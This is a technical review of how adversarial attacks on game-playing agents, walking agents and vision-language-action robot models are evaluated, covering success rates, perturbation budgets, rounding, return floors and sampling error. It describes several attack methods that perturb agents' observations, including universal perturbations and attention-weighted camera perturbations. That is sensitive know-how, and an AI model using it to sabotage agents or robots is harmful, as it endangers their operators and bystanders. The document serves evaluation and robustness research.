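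An attack's implementation can affect its success rate more than the method does. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced an attack that reached close to 100 percent on every network tested when minimising the L0 or L1 norm, including defended networks on which older attacks often failed. When Cinà and colleagues ran one library's version of that attack with the L1 norm, it succeeded on only 38 percent of images. They used other networks and a cap of 2,000 passes per image, but two other L1 attacks reached 100 percent under the same conditions, so the low figure reflects the implementation or its settings. Cinà and colleagues treat any rate below 100 percent without a perturbation budget as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly.

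Some defences make attacks fail by giving the attacker gradients that point in a useless direction, even though a successful perturbation may be close by. The guide calls this gradient masking. It recommends doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises, and trying attacks that use no gradients. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based one fails, the defence is probably masking the gradient. These checks matter for interpreting the low success rates of the Carlini-Wagner attack against some defended agents, which the next section covers.

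Rounding can undo an attack when the attacker saves the perturbed picture. The solver treats pixel values as real numbers, so it may rely on changes smaller than half a brightness level (about 0.002), which rounding erases. An L2 perturbation spread evenly over a Pong observation therefore vanishes if its norm is below about 168 × 0.00196 = 0.33.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) measured this loss in 20 published tools for attacking or verifying image classifiers, at their default settings. Rounding reduced the success rate of 14 of them.

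| Attack | ASR before rounding | ASR after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% |

L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, minimises a weighted sum of distortion and loss. The attacks were run on different networks and sometimes different datasets, so the table can't be used to rank them. But the pattern is consistent with minimum-norm attacks stopping just past the decision boundary. DeepFool, for instance, enlarges its final perturbation by only 2 percent to make sure it crosses the boundary.

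A second test supports this explanation. The researchers ran iterated FGSM from another library, whose default settings include a binary search for the point where the label changes. This search turned a fixed-budget attack into one that stops at the boundary, and the share of successes lost to rounding rose from zero to 90 percent.

Attackers can avoid much of the loss from rounding. The Carlini-Wagner attack has an optional greedy search that adjusts one pixel at a time after rounding, which raised its true success rate considerably without adding distortion. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down. Boundary projection kept its 100 percent success rate on ImageNet even when the researchers rounded only at the end, but its mean distortion was 1.43, compared with 0.28 when they applied its own rounding method at every iteration.

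For an agent, rounding matters only if the perturbation has to pass through an ordinary image, as it does when the attacker alters the screen or the camera's picture. An attacker who can write directly to the policy's input after the software has scaled it to decimals between 0 and 1 can use changes of any size.

### Large fixed budgets

A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the same curve. With a perfect solver, it succeeds on the observations whose minimum distance is at most ε, so it succeeds on every observation once ε reaches the largest minimum distance. In the invented example, attack A reaches 100 percent at a budget of 3 and attack B at 9. At a budget of 10, both rates would be 100 percent, as uninformative as rates with no budget.

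The guide gives an extreme case for images. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. A classifier can then do no better than guess. A deterministic Pong agent that receives a grey screen at every step will repeat one action for the whole game. If it normally chose each of the six actions equally often, the grey screen alone would change five-sixths of its choices, or 83 percent. An attacker who also searches the other pictures within the budget could change more.

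Reaching 100 percent is a useful test of the attack itself. The guide tells researchers to keep increasing the budget until the attack always succeeds, and to suspect a fault if the success rate ever falls as the budget rises. FGSM can fail this test because it searches in only one direction. Increasing ε lengthens its step, but the step may still miss every region where the output changes, or overshoot one.

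Attackers can also turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by repeating it with different budgets and keeping the smallest that works. Cinà and colleagues did this for every fixed-budget attack in their benchmark. APGD, a variant of PGD, then reached 100 percent success on their smaller image dataset under both the L2 and L∞ norms and ranked among the best attacks for finding small perturbations.

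### A changed action and a lower return

A minimum-norm attack on an agent usually guarantees only that the action changes at the perturbed step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as finding the smallest distance to a decision boundary beyond which the agent's action is not optimal. The new action may be only slightly worse than the optimal one.

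Q-values give the cost of a single changed action. If the attacker changes action a to a′ in state s and leaves the rest of the episode alone, then

expected loss of return = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

If the two Q-values are equal, the attack succeeds at that step without reducing the agent's expected return. The argument for saturation therefore applies only to step-level ASR and does not show that the return will fall.

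Searching for the smallest perturbation can even favour harmless changes. DeepFool estimates the distance to each alternative label by dividing the gap between two outputs by the length of the difference between their gradients, and it moves towards the nearest. For a DQN, whose outputs are its estimated Q-values, the estimate is

distance to a′ ≈ (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) / ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q(s, a′)‖

where the gradients are with respect to the observation. Suppose the Q-values are 0.90 for "right", 0.89 for "right with fire" and 0.40 for "left", and the gradient difference has length 2 for both alternatives. The estimated distances are 0.005 to "right with fire" and 0.25 to "left". The attack will choose "right with fire", and the paddle will move as before. In a real network, actions with the same effect may also have similar gradients, which would make the denominator smaller and weaken this tendency.

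Some researchers instead make damage part of the attacker's goal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value. It contrasts this with image classification, where any wrong label counts as a success. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a shooting game where the best action is to stay and shoot, while staying without shooting can get the agent killed. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* requires an attack to keep the agent's return low, work in real time and evade known detection methods.

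An experiment with a different kind of attack shows how much the choice of state can matter. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes actions from an agent playing Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. One strategy removed the agent's best action in the three situations where frequency multiplied by the value the agent would lose was highest. The agent's average reward was −0.29 ± 0.09, compared with −0.19 ± 0.06 when the attacker chose situations at random. The uncertainty is large for a difference of 0.10, but random removal also had to cover many more situations to do nearly as much damage.

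### The effect of episode length

Episode-level ASR can approach 100 percent for a separate reason, which is that a long episode gives the attacker many chances. Let p be the probability that attacking a given step ruins the episode, and suppose the T perturbed steps are independent. If one success is enough, as with the robot carrying a full glass, the agent survives only when all T attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^T. The attack's success rate is therefore

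episode-level ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.05 and T = 100, this is 99.4 percent. Here p differs from step-level ASR. A minimum-norm attack might change the action at every perturbed step and still have p = 0.05, if only one changed action in twenty is fatal.

Long episodes hide differences between attacks. Doubling p from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the rate over 100 steps from 99.4 to 99.997 percent, a difference no practical experiment would detect. Over ten steps, the same doubling raises it from 40 to 65 percent.

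The opposite happens when every step has to succeed, as in the earlier example of 40 targeted actions in a row. If p is now the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action at a given step, then

episode-level ASR = p^T

With p = 0.99 and T = 100, this is 37 percent. Raising p to 0.999 increases it to 90 percent. For tasks like this, a difference of less than one percentage point between step-level rates near 100 percent is worth measuring carefully.

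Many tasks fall between these extremes, because the agent can recover from a few mistakes. If it fails after m successful attacks, the chance of at least m successes in T steps comes from the binomial distribution. For p = 0.05 and T = 100:

| Successes needed to ruin the episode | Episode-level ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 2.8% |

Successes and failures within a real episode tend to come in runs, so the attempts are not independent. The formulas therefore overstate the success rate when one success is enough and understate it when every step must succeed. Suppose the 100 steps form ten blocks of ten, and all the attempts in a block succeed or fail together, leaving only ten independent chances. With p = 0.05, the rate when one success is enough falls from 99.4 to 40 percent. With p = 0.99, the rate when every step must succeed rises from 37 to 90 percent.

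Differences between episodes have the same effect. If p is 0.10 in half of the episodes and zero in the other half, the average is still 0.05, but the attack can ruin only half of the episodes, no matter how long they last.

Differences between steps within an episode have the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker must control all 100 steps of an episode, and the attack always works on 99 of them and never on the other. The average success rate per step is 0.99, for which the formula gives 37 percent, but the true rate is zero. When one success is enough, the effect is small for 100 steps with an average of 0.05. If the attack always works on five steps and never on the other 95, the true rate is 100 percent and the formula gives 99.4 percent.

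The attack can change the number of steps in an episode. If the attacker delays a robot without stopping it, the robot takes more steps to finish, which gives the attacker more attempts. A fatal mistake ends the episode and leaves the remaining attempts unused.

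## Experiments on game-playing and walking agents

An attack can change an agent's action at every step and still leave much of its return intact. Ali and colleagues (2022) measured both step-level ASR and return for the ACADIA attacks, and the two often did not match. Their agents are simple by current standards, but the study covers enough combinations of attack, game and defence to show the mismatch clearly.

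### The ACADIA experiment

Ali and colleagues attacked DQN agents that played the Atari games Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They also attacked a simulated two-legged walker trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that can handle continuous actions.

Each of these agents also had a version defended with RADIAL, a training method that penalises the errors that small perturbations could cause. Another walking agent used ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it.

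The attacker had white-box access and perturbed every time step, and the researchers ran each experiment 100 times. Most of the attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the three ACADIA methods, had an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ACADIA methods start with a small step in a random direction and then follow the gradient for 20 iterations. iACADIA uses the gradient alone. miACADIA adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier iterations and helps the attack escape poor local maxima. aiACADIA uses momentum and also adapts its step size.

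Unlike the other attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack used the L2 norm and had no stated budget. It performed best when Ali and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations. They also ran it for 100 and 120 iterations, which took about as long as their own attacks, and for 20, the number used for the other iterative methods.

The table gives the step-level ASR and then the average return for some of the untargeted attacks. "CW" stands for Carlini-Wagner and is shown with its number of iterations.

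| Agent | CW, 1,000 | CW, 20 | PGD | FGSM | miACADIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / −21 | 100% / −21 | 100% / −21 | 85% / −21 | 100% / −21 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 3% / +20.9 | 3% / +20.7 | 99% / −20.9 | 28% / +20.7 | 99% / −20.9 |
| BankHeist | 100% / 0 | 100% / 550 | 100% / 6 | 100% / 0 | 100% / 0 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 3% / 252 | 3% / 309 | 99% / 2.3 | 47% / 0 | 100% / 1.6 |
| RoadRunner | 95% / 0 | 98% / 8,600 | 99% / 200 | 79% / 100 | 99% / 33 |
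| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 1% / 14,000 | 2% / 14,000 | 99% / 17 | 91% / 247 | 100% / 0 |
| Walker | 100% / −7 | 100% / −5 | 100% / 71 | 100% / 52 | 100% / 52 |
| Walker, ATLA | 100% / −14 | 82% / −7 | 98% / 330 | 96% / 351 | 100% / 322 |
| Walker, RADIAL | 98% / −14 | 98% / −18 | 100% / −49 | 100% / −49 | 100% / −50 |

### Success rates that disagree with returns

On undefended BankHeist, Carlini-Wagner with 20 iterations and PGD both have a 100 percent success rate, but the agent's return is 550 under Carlini-Wagner and 6 under PGD. Minimum-norm attacks tend to favour harmless changes, which may explain part of the gap but can't explain all of it, because Carlini-Wagner with 1,000 iterations also has a 100 percent success rate and reduces the return to 0. With 100 iterations, it changes only 91 percent of the actions, but the return is 450, which is lower than with 20 iterations.

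FGSM shows the opposite mismatch on the defended BankHeist agent. It changes only 47 percent of the actions, but the agent scores zero. On the undefended RoadRunner agent, success rate and return rank two attacks in opposite orders. Carlini-Wagner with 20 iterations has a success rate of 98 percent, compared with 79 percent for FGSM, but leaves the agent with 86 times the return that FGSM does.

The share of changed actions that an agent can tolerate also varies between games. The defended Pong agent still won almost every point when FGSM changed 28 percent of its actions.

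The walker defended with ATLA earns a return of about 4,000 when it isn't attacked. miACADIA has a 100 percent success rate against it and lowers the return to 322. Carlini-Wagner with 20 iterations has a success rate of only 82 percent but lowers the return further, to −7. Ali and colleagues explain that their attacks push the agent away from its best action without pushing it towards the worst one. Their threshold for continuous actions doesn't distinguish between the two either.

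The largest improvements in success rate that Ali and colleagues report for their methods come with almost no difference in the agent's return. They report a gain over PGD of up to 22 percentage points, which matches the targeted attacks on undefended RoadRunner, where miACADIA scores 98 percent and PGD 76. The return is 0 under both. They also report a gain of up to 24 points over MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM with repeated steps and momentum. That matches the untargeted attacks on defended Pong, where the returns are −20.9 and −20.5.

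In the targeted tests on defended BankHeist, the L∞ attacks have success rates from 47 to 92 percent, but all the returns lie between 2.3 and 4. FGSM has the lowest success rate and also the lowest return. Because the target actions were random, a perfect targeted attack would make the agent play at random, which is bad but not the worst possible play. An attack that misses its targets can lower the return just as much.

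The 100 runs also provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would. Against undefended agents, Carlini-Wagner with 120 iterations gave a return of 630 on BankHeist and 11,700 on RoadRunner, both with a standard deviation of zero. Every run in each game must therefore have ended with the same score, as happens when a deterministic agent replays the same game under a deterministic attack. Such repeated runs count as one observation, so some of the mismatches might shrink or reverse from other starting states. Still, a gap as large as 550 to 6 proves that a success rate of 100 percent doesn't determine the return.

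### Carlini-Wagner's 3 percent on defended Pong

PGD changes 99 percent of the actions of the Pong agent defended with RADIAL, but Carlini-Wagner changes only 3 percent. Small perturbations that work are therefore easy to find, and the 3 percent result reflects Carlini-Wagner's failure to find them rather than near-immunity in the agent.

Carlini-Wagner could also have used PGD's perturbations, since it had no stated limit on L2 norm. For the usual Pong observation of 28,224 numbers, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 8/255 × 168 = 5.3. The screens differed between the two attacks because the agent lost one set of games and won the other, but it is hard to see how that could account for a gap of 96 points.

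The attack success rate was 3 percent whether the solver ran for 20, 100, 120 or 1,000 iterations. But in the targeted tests on undefended Pong, going from 120 iterations to 1,000 raised the rate from 16 to 100 percent, so the lower rate there was due to too few iterations.

A likelier cause on the defended agent is the constant c in the quantity that the L2 version minimises, ‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ), where the penalty g is positive until the action changes. If g is roughly linear near x, the two terms balance when

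‖δ‖ = c‖∇g‖ / 2

and the distance to the decision boundary is g(x)/‖∇g‖. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only if

c ≥ 2g(x) / ‖∇g‖²

A defence that halves the gradient makes the necessary c four times larger. A value that works on an undefended agent can then be too small for the solver to reach the boundary, however long it runs. The binary search over c normally prevents this, but Ali and colleagues neither report the value of c nor indicate that they searched for it, so this explanation is a guess.

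Carlini-Wagner has a success rate of 97 percent or more on the walker defended with RADIAL, which suggests that the paper's conclusion that the attack performs poorly against defences is too broad. The 3 percent result shows only that one attack failed with one set of settings. A researcher who had tried only that attack would have called a very fragile agent safe.

### What the missing distortions leave open

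Ali and colleagues report success rates, returns and computing times, but not the distortions that the attacks achieved. This matters less when comparing attacks that share the L∞ budget, since none of them can change any input value by more than 8/255. Carlini-Wagner does not share that limit, so its success rate is harder to compare with theirs without the distortions.

In the standard version of the ATLA walker, an observation is 17 numbers giving joint angles, positions and speeds, so a perturbation of at most 8/255 in each has an L2 norm of no more than 0.13. The results don't show whether Carlini-Wagner brought the return down to −7 with a norm of 0.05, which would make it far better than miACADIA, or needed a norm of 2, in which case the comparison is between a large perturbation and a small one.

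For the same reason, the study does not show that ACADIA needs less distortion than Carlini-Wagner or is harder to detect. Ali and colleagues describe Carlini-Wagner as highly detectable but report no measurement of detectability.

The study also doesn't report unattacked returns for the Atari agents. The defended BankHeist agent scores between 252 and 390 under untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks that change at most 3 percent of its actions. That could be its normal score, or the few changed actions could have taken away most of its points. The walker defended with RADIAL earns about −50 under miACADIA, less than the undefended walker's 52, but its unattacked return is also missing, so readers can't tell whether it could walk without the attack.

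On an ordinary processor, computing an untargeted perturbation for Pong took 716 milliseconds with 1,000 iterations of Carlini-Wagner, 126 with miACADIA and 6 with FGSM. This comparison of computing times doesn't depend on distortion.

### The floor under the return

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing attacks by return, but return also has a limit. A Pong agent can't score below −21. In the ACADIA study, ten of the eleven untargeted attack settings reached that score against the undefended agent, and the other reached −19. FGSM reached −21 while changing only 85 percent of the actions.

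*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows the same floor with different attacks, and shows that it is less pronounced in other games. The paper introduces a two-stage attack that first trains a separate "deceptive" policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. Damage over the whole episode is therefore part of the goal from the start.

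The researchers compared it with three older methods. The critic attack uses estimates of future reward to steer the agent towards bad actions. The two versions of maximal action difference (MAD) push the agent away from its original choice without accounting for how the new action affects reward. The researchers ran each method with FGSM and with ten iterations of PGD. The returns below are averages over five episodes for agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another standard algorithm. All the attacks on a given game used the same L2 noise level.

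| Attack | Pong | Qbert | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 13,564 | 634 |
| Critic, FGSM | −21.0 | 168 | 150 |
| Critic, PGD | −21.0 | 437 | 148 |
| Deterministic MAD, FGSM | −21.0 | 193 | 109 |
| Deterministic MAD, PGD | −21.0 | 412 | 140 |
| Stochastic MAD, FGSM | −21.0 | 156 | 183 |
| Stochastic MAD, PGD | −20.8 | 341 | 133 |
| Two-stage, FGSM | −21.0 | 47 | 80 |
| Two-stage, PGD | −21.0 | 301 | 27 |

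Seven of the eight attacks tie in Pong. In Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, the agent's return under the weakest attack is nine times its return under the strongest. But the attacks look nearly equal when measured by the percentage of return lost, because the weakest removes 96.8 percent and the strongest 99.7 percent. The attacks differ more on this scale in Space Invaders, where losses range from 71 to 96 percent.

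In Qbert, FGSM does more damage than PGD with all four methods. PGD would normally be the stronger attack, because it takes ten steps towards the attacker's goal and FGSM takes only one. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because each result comes from only five episodes, but the pattern fits the ACADIA results, where an attack that is better at changing actions can be worse at lowering the return.

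Differences between attacks in Pong can reappear when the noise budget is smaller. Against a DQN agent, with half the noise level of the A2C test, returns ranged from −18.3 to −21.0. The two-stage attack still forced the minimum score of −21.0 with both FGSM and PGD, while most of the other attacks did not. The two tests used different agents as well as different budgets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but any attack must fail to force the minimum score if its budget is small enough.

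The paper also gives a reason why an attack that changes every action may never produce the lowest return. For example, an agent on a grid might earn +1 in one end square and −1 in another, with the routes to both passing through a square where it has to move right. If an attack changes a deterministic agent's action everywhere, the agent won't move right there and will reach neither end square. To force the lowest return, the attacker must leave the action at that square unchanged and change a later one, which keeps the step-level ASR below 100 percent.

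Walking agents' scores have more room to fall. A two-legged walker that earns 4,491 without an attack earned 4,131 under the critic attack, 902 under stochastic MAD and −30 under the two-stage attack. These attacks all had an L∞ budget of 0.15, and their results are averages over 50 episodes. The ranking of the attacks depends on the agent's body. On a simulated cheetah, an older attack that trains a network to produce perturbations lowered the return to −658, compared with −315 for the two-stage attack. The cheetah loses reward by running backwards, so its return can fall well below zero.

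### One perturbation for a whole game

When attacks result in the same return, researchers can still compare their speed and visibility. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* makes this comparison for universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once and adds to every observation. Ordinary attacks may be too slow to keep up with the agent.

To compute the perturbation, the attacker records the agent's observations for one episode and copies its network. The attacker then keeps only the observations at which the choice of action seems to matter, judging this by the variance of the agent's Q-values after a softmax. If all the actions look equally good, the variance is close to zero and the attacker discards the observation.

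The attacker starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through the saved observations. Wherever the current perturbation doesn't change the action, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds it, and cuts the total back to the L∞ budget. The process stops when the perturbation changes the action on a chosen share of the saved observations, or after a maximum number of rounds. That share is a step-level success rate, but the attacker uses it only to decide when to stop. The researchers judge the finished attack by the agent's return.

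They tested three versions on agents for Breakout, Freeway and Pong, trained with three algorithms. The attacks removed up to 100 percent of the return with an L∞ budget of only 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. Earlier attacks reduced the return about as much, so the advantage of the new ones was speed. Adding a universal perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks, while the agents took about 0.6 milliseconds to respond.

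Universal perturbations also defeated a defence called Visual Foresight, which could fully restore an agent's performance under earlier attacks. Agents trained with a robust method resisted better, but their resistance weakened at perturbation budgets above 0.05, and in Pong the attack completely destroyed their performance.

### Two studies from 2026

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the agent's return and reports no success rate. Its attack, AAT, trains a transformer to produce each perturbation from recent observations, actions and perturbations. AAT also estimates how much damage a perturbation can do and favours the more harmful ones.

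The table gives the range of average returns across four agents, each trained with a different algorithm. In the black-box tests, the attacker used substitute agents. The two-stage attack trains a deceptive policy.

| Test | No attack | FGSM | Two-stage | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, white-box | 356 to 427 | 34 to 41 | 6 to 34 | 6 to 8 |
| Breakout, black-box | 356 to 427 | 118 to 130 | 44 to 89 | 20 to 28 |
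| Pong, white-box | 19.8 to 21.0 | −20.5 to −19.6 | −19.8 to −12.5 | −21.0 to −19.9 |
| Pong, black-box | 19.8 to 21.0 | 18.4 to 20.3 | −13.4 to −8.2 | −19.0 to −16.1 |

In white-box Pong, a simple attack (FGSM) again performs about as well as a sophisticated one (AAT). The average return over the four agents is −20.2 under FGSM and −20.4 under AAT, and FGSM does slightly better against one of them. In the black-box test, the same two attacks are almost 38 points apart because FGSM's perturbations hardly transfer to the target agents. The attacks also differ against Pong agents defended by adversarial training, which includes attacked observations in the training data. FGSM left these agents with returns of 16 to 19, and AAT left them with −8 to −12.

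The two-stage attack reached a return of −21 in all the Pong tests in its original paper, but no lower than −19.8 here. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents and budgets were different, but they show that a return from one paper is a poor benchmark for an attack in another.

Some of the AAT results need more caution because most of the black-box averages in the main comparisons for Qbert and Space Invaders are identical to the white-box ones. For AAT against the Qbert DQN agent, both averages are 50.56, but a separate test of the same method gives a black-box return of 598.55. The Pong and Breakout results don't have this problem. He and colleagues also compare the distortion of the attacks, which is discussed in a later section.

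*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacks world-model agents and measures both changed actions and lost return. These agents learn to predict how their environment will develop and use those predictions to choose actions or to train. They also remember earlier observations, so a perturbation can affect later decisions even if it doesn't change the action at the step where it occurs.

WMAttack searches for the best settings of existing attacks. It starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them, and uses a language model to propose new ones in light of the results. Its score rewards lost return and changed actions, and it penalises long computing times and erratic results. The measure of changed actions, the flip rate, is step-level ASR under another name. The normalised drop is

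drop = (clean return − return under attack) / (|clean return| + 1)

On 26 Atari tasks with a DreamerV3 agent, WMAttack reached an average drop of 1.034 and a flip rate of 66 percent, while the better of two rival search methods reached 0.497 and 40 percent. The game PrivateEye inflates WMAttack's average drop because its drop of 7.146 is far larger than that of any other game. Without PrivateEye, the average drop is 0.79 for WMAttack and 0.42 for the rival, still a large improvement.

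Flip rates are not saturated in these tests, but they are no better as a guide to damage:

| Task | Flip rate | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, walk | 100% | 0.884 |
| Reacher, easy | 94% | 0.139 |
| Walker, stand | 92% | 0.149 |
| Reacher, hard | 90% | 0.860 |
| Acrobot, swing up | 33% | 0.986 |
| Pong | 32% | 1.971 |

All six results come from attacks with an L∞ budget of 10/255. The two reacher tasks make the best comparison, because they use the same simulated arm and the same attack method. The arm has to touch a target, which is smaller in the hard version. The attack changes about the same share of actions in both versions, but the loss of return is six times larger in the hard one.

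The flip rate for continuous tasks also depends on how a changed action is counted. Guo and colleagues add up the changes over all of the agent's motors, whereas Ali and colleagues average them. Guo and colleagues count a flip if the total exceeds a small threshold, so a body with many motors can pass it even when each motor's action changes only slightly. In the 20 continuous-control tasks, flip rates range from 33 to 83 percent for bodies with one motor and from 83 to 100 percent for those with four or more.

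In Pong, the drop of 1.971 may be the floor again. If the agent's clean return was 19.6, that drop means it lost every point, and the two rival methods, with drops of 1.942 and 1.935, left it at about −20.4 and −20.3. Guo and colleagues don't list the clean returns, so this can't be checked. The Freeway results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The attack changed 52 percent of the actions, but the drop was exactly zero, as it was for every other attack on Freeway. This would happen if the agent never scored a point even without an attack.

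## Experiments on robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Studies of VLA models mostly count failed tasks, and even this stricter rate can reach 100 percent. An attack that covers part of the camera image with a bright patch and one that makes changes that are hard to see can both cause a robot to fail every episode.

### A bright patch and a faint perturbation

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open-source model that controls a robot arm using pictures from a single camera. The paper tested a separate version of OpenVLA on each of LIBERO's four task suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). It ran each suite's ten tasks 50 times each, for 500 rollouts (complete episodes) per suite. The failure rate it reports is the same measure as task-failure ASR.

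The ADVLA attack computes a new perturbation of the camera picture at every time step, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 in the main test. The attacker needs access only to the part of OpenVLA that processes images. Three variants use the model's attention, which indicates which parts of the picture it relies on most. ADVLA-AW puts more of the perturbation in those parts, and ADVLA-TKM changes less than 10 percent of the picture. ADVLA-TKL can change the whole picture but is designed to disrupt only the model's representation of the important parts.

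*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rival attack, UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack). UADA adds one colourful patch to the camera's view to push the arm's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. It can change the pixels that the patch covers by any amount.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average failure rate |
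|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 17.2% | 11.8% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADVLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADVLA-AW | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADVLA-TKM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADVLA-TKL | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |

UADA can change a pixel by 255 brightness levels, enough to turn black into white, while ADVLA changes no pixel by more than four. But UADA's perturbation is smaller under the L0 norm, which counts the pixels changed. A typical UADA patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 5 percent, while the basic version of ADVLA can change every pixel.

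The attacks also differ in computing time, but by less than the several orders of magnitude that Zhang and colleagues describe. UADA needs about 15 hours on one processor to produce a patch for the Spatial suite. ADVLA needs only 0.06 seconds per iteration, but it has to run again at every step. At six iterations, or 0.36 seconds, per step, attacking 500 failed Spatial episodes takes about 11 hours if each lasts 220 steps. ADVLA's advantage is that the attacker can start at once, though a finished UADA patch can be reused without further computation.

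### What smaller budgets show

Zhang and colleagues also varied the budget. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24.3% | 25.2% | 23.9% |
| ADVLA | 39.2% | 90.7% | 100% |
| ADVLA-AW | 47.4% | 92.4% | 100% |
| ADVLA-TKM | 39.1% | 91.4% | 100% |
| ADVLA-TKL | 38.2% | 87.5% | 100% |

The four versions of ADVLA tie at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They are up to five points apart at 4/255, and ADVLA-AW leads the others by at least eight points at 2/255. Random noise has almost no effect at any of these budgets.

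However, the number of iterations also rises with the budget, from two at 2/255 to four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of distortion. In a separate test, the researchers kept the budget at 4/255 and changed only the number of iterations. The attack success rate of the basic version of ADVLA rose from 90.7 percent with four iterations to over 99 percent with five and 100 percent with six. The main results at 4/255 use six iterations, which is why they are higher than those in the table.

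The rates at 2/255 may be low for the same reason. Each iteration moves a pixel by at most one brightness level, so two iterations can do little to correct a bad start. ADVLA-AW's lead could mean that it needs less distortion than the other versions, or only that it finds a good perturbation in fewer iterations. Running all four versions at 2/255 until more iterations stopped helping would distinguish between these explanations.

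### Sampling error near 100 percent

ADVLA-TKL reached 99.4 percent on the Spatial suite and the other attacks reached 100 percent, but with 500 rollouts, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true rate. If an attack makes the robot fail with probability p, the chance of 500 failures in 500 independent rollouts is p^500. This equals 5 percent when

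p = 0.05^(1/500) = 0.994

For an attack with a perfect score, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the true success rate is 99.4 percent, so its true rate could equal the rate that ADVLA-TKL recorded.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. ADVLA-TKL caused 497 failures and a rival caused 500, so the robot completed three of the 1,000 rollouts. If the attacks were equally strong, the chance that all three would fall on the same side is

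2 × (500 × 499 × 498) / (1000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.25

This is the two-sided p-value, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. An attack would have to miss six of 500 rollouts, a success rate of 98.8 percent, before the p-value for its difference from a perfect score fell below 0.05. Five misses give a p-value of 0.06.

Pooling the suites changes the conclusion. ADVLA-TKL failed in eight of 2,000 rollouts and the competing attacks failed in none, a difference with a p-value of about 0.008. ADVLA-TKL may be slightly weaker with these settings, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

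Small differences near 100 percent also take many rollouts to measure. A researcher needs roughly 2,900 rollouts per attack to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 99.5 and 99.9 percent, but only about 390 to tell 40 percent from 50. Researchers can therefore compare attacks with fewer rollouts if they lower the budget until the attacks sometimes fail.

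These calculations are easier when a paper reports counts. *RoboSeed* (2026), which evaluates robot models without adversarial attacks, reports results such as 487 successes out of 500. Some percentages in the ADVLA sweep do not match a whole number of rollouts. For example, a rate of 98.5 percent on the Long suite would require 492.5 failures out of 500. That figure may be an average of several runs, in which case its sampling error is different.

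### Why 500 rollouts may not be 500 samples

These calculations assume that the samples are independent, but steps within an episode are not, because an early mistake changes everything the robot sees afterwards. Counting the 100,000 steps in 500 rollouts of 200 steps as separate successes would therefore overstate the precision, raising the lower bound from 99.4 to 99.997 percent.

Rollouts of the same task also tend to have similar outcomes. In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, the average failure rate under one patch was 57.2 percent on the Goal suite, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points across the ten tasks. If every task had the same true failure rate, the standard deviation with 50 rollouts per task would be only about 7 points. These 500 rollouts therefore give only about as precise an estimate of the failure rate on new tasks of the same sort as 40 independent rollouts would.

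When the attack success rate reaches 100 percent, this variation disappears from the results, but the number of tasks still limits how far the results generalize. Suppose an attack makes the robot fail every rollout of all ten tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of similar tasks where the attack would do the same is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent. More rollouts of the same ten tasks would not raise this bound.

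Rollouts that share a patch are also dependent. UADA uses one patch for many rollouts, so 500 rollouts are enough to estimate that patch's attack success rate well, but they test only one of the patches UADA can produce, and running the method again might give a better or worse one.

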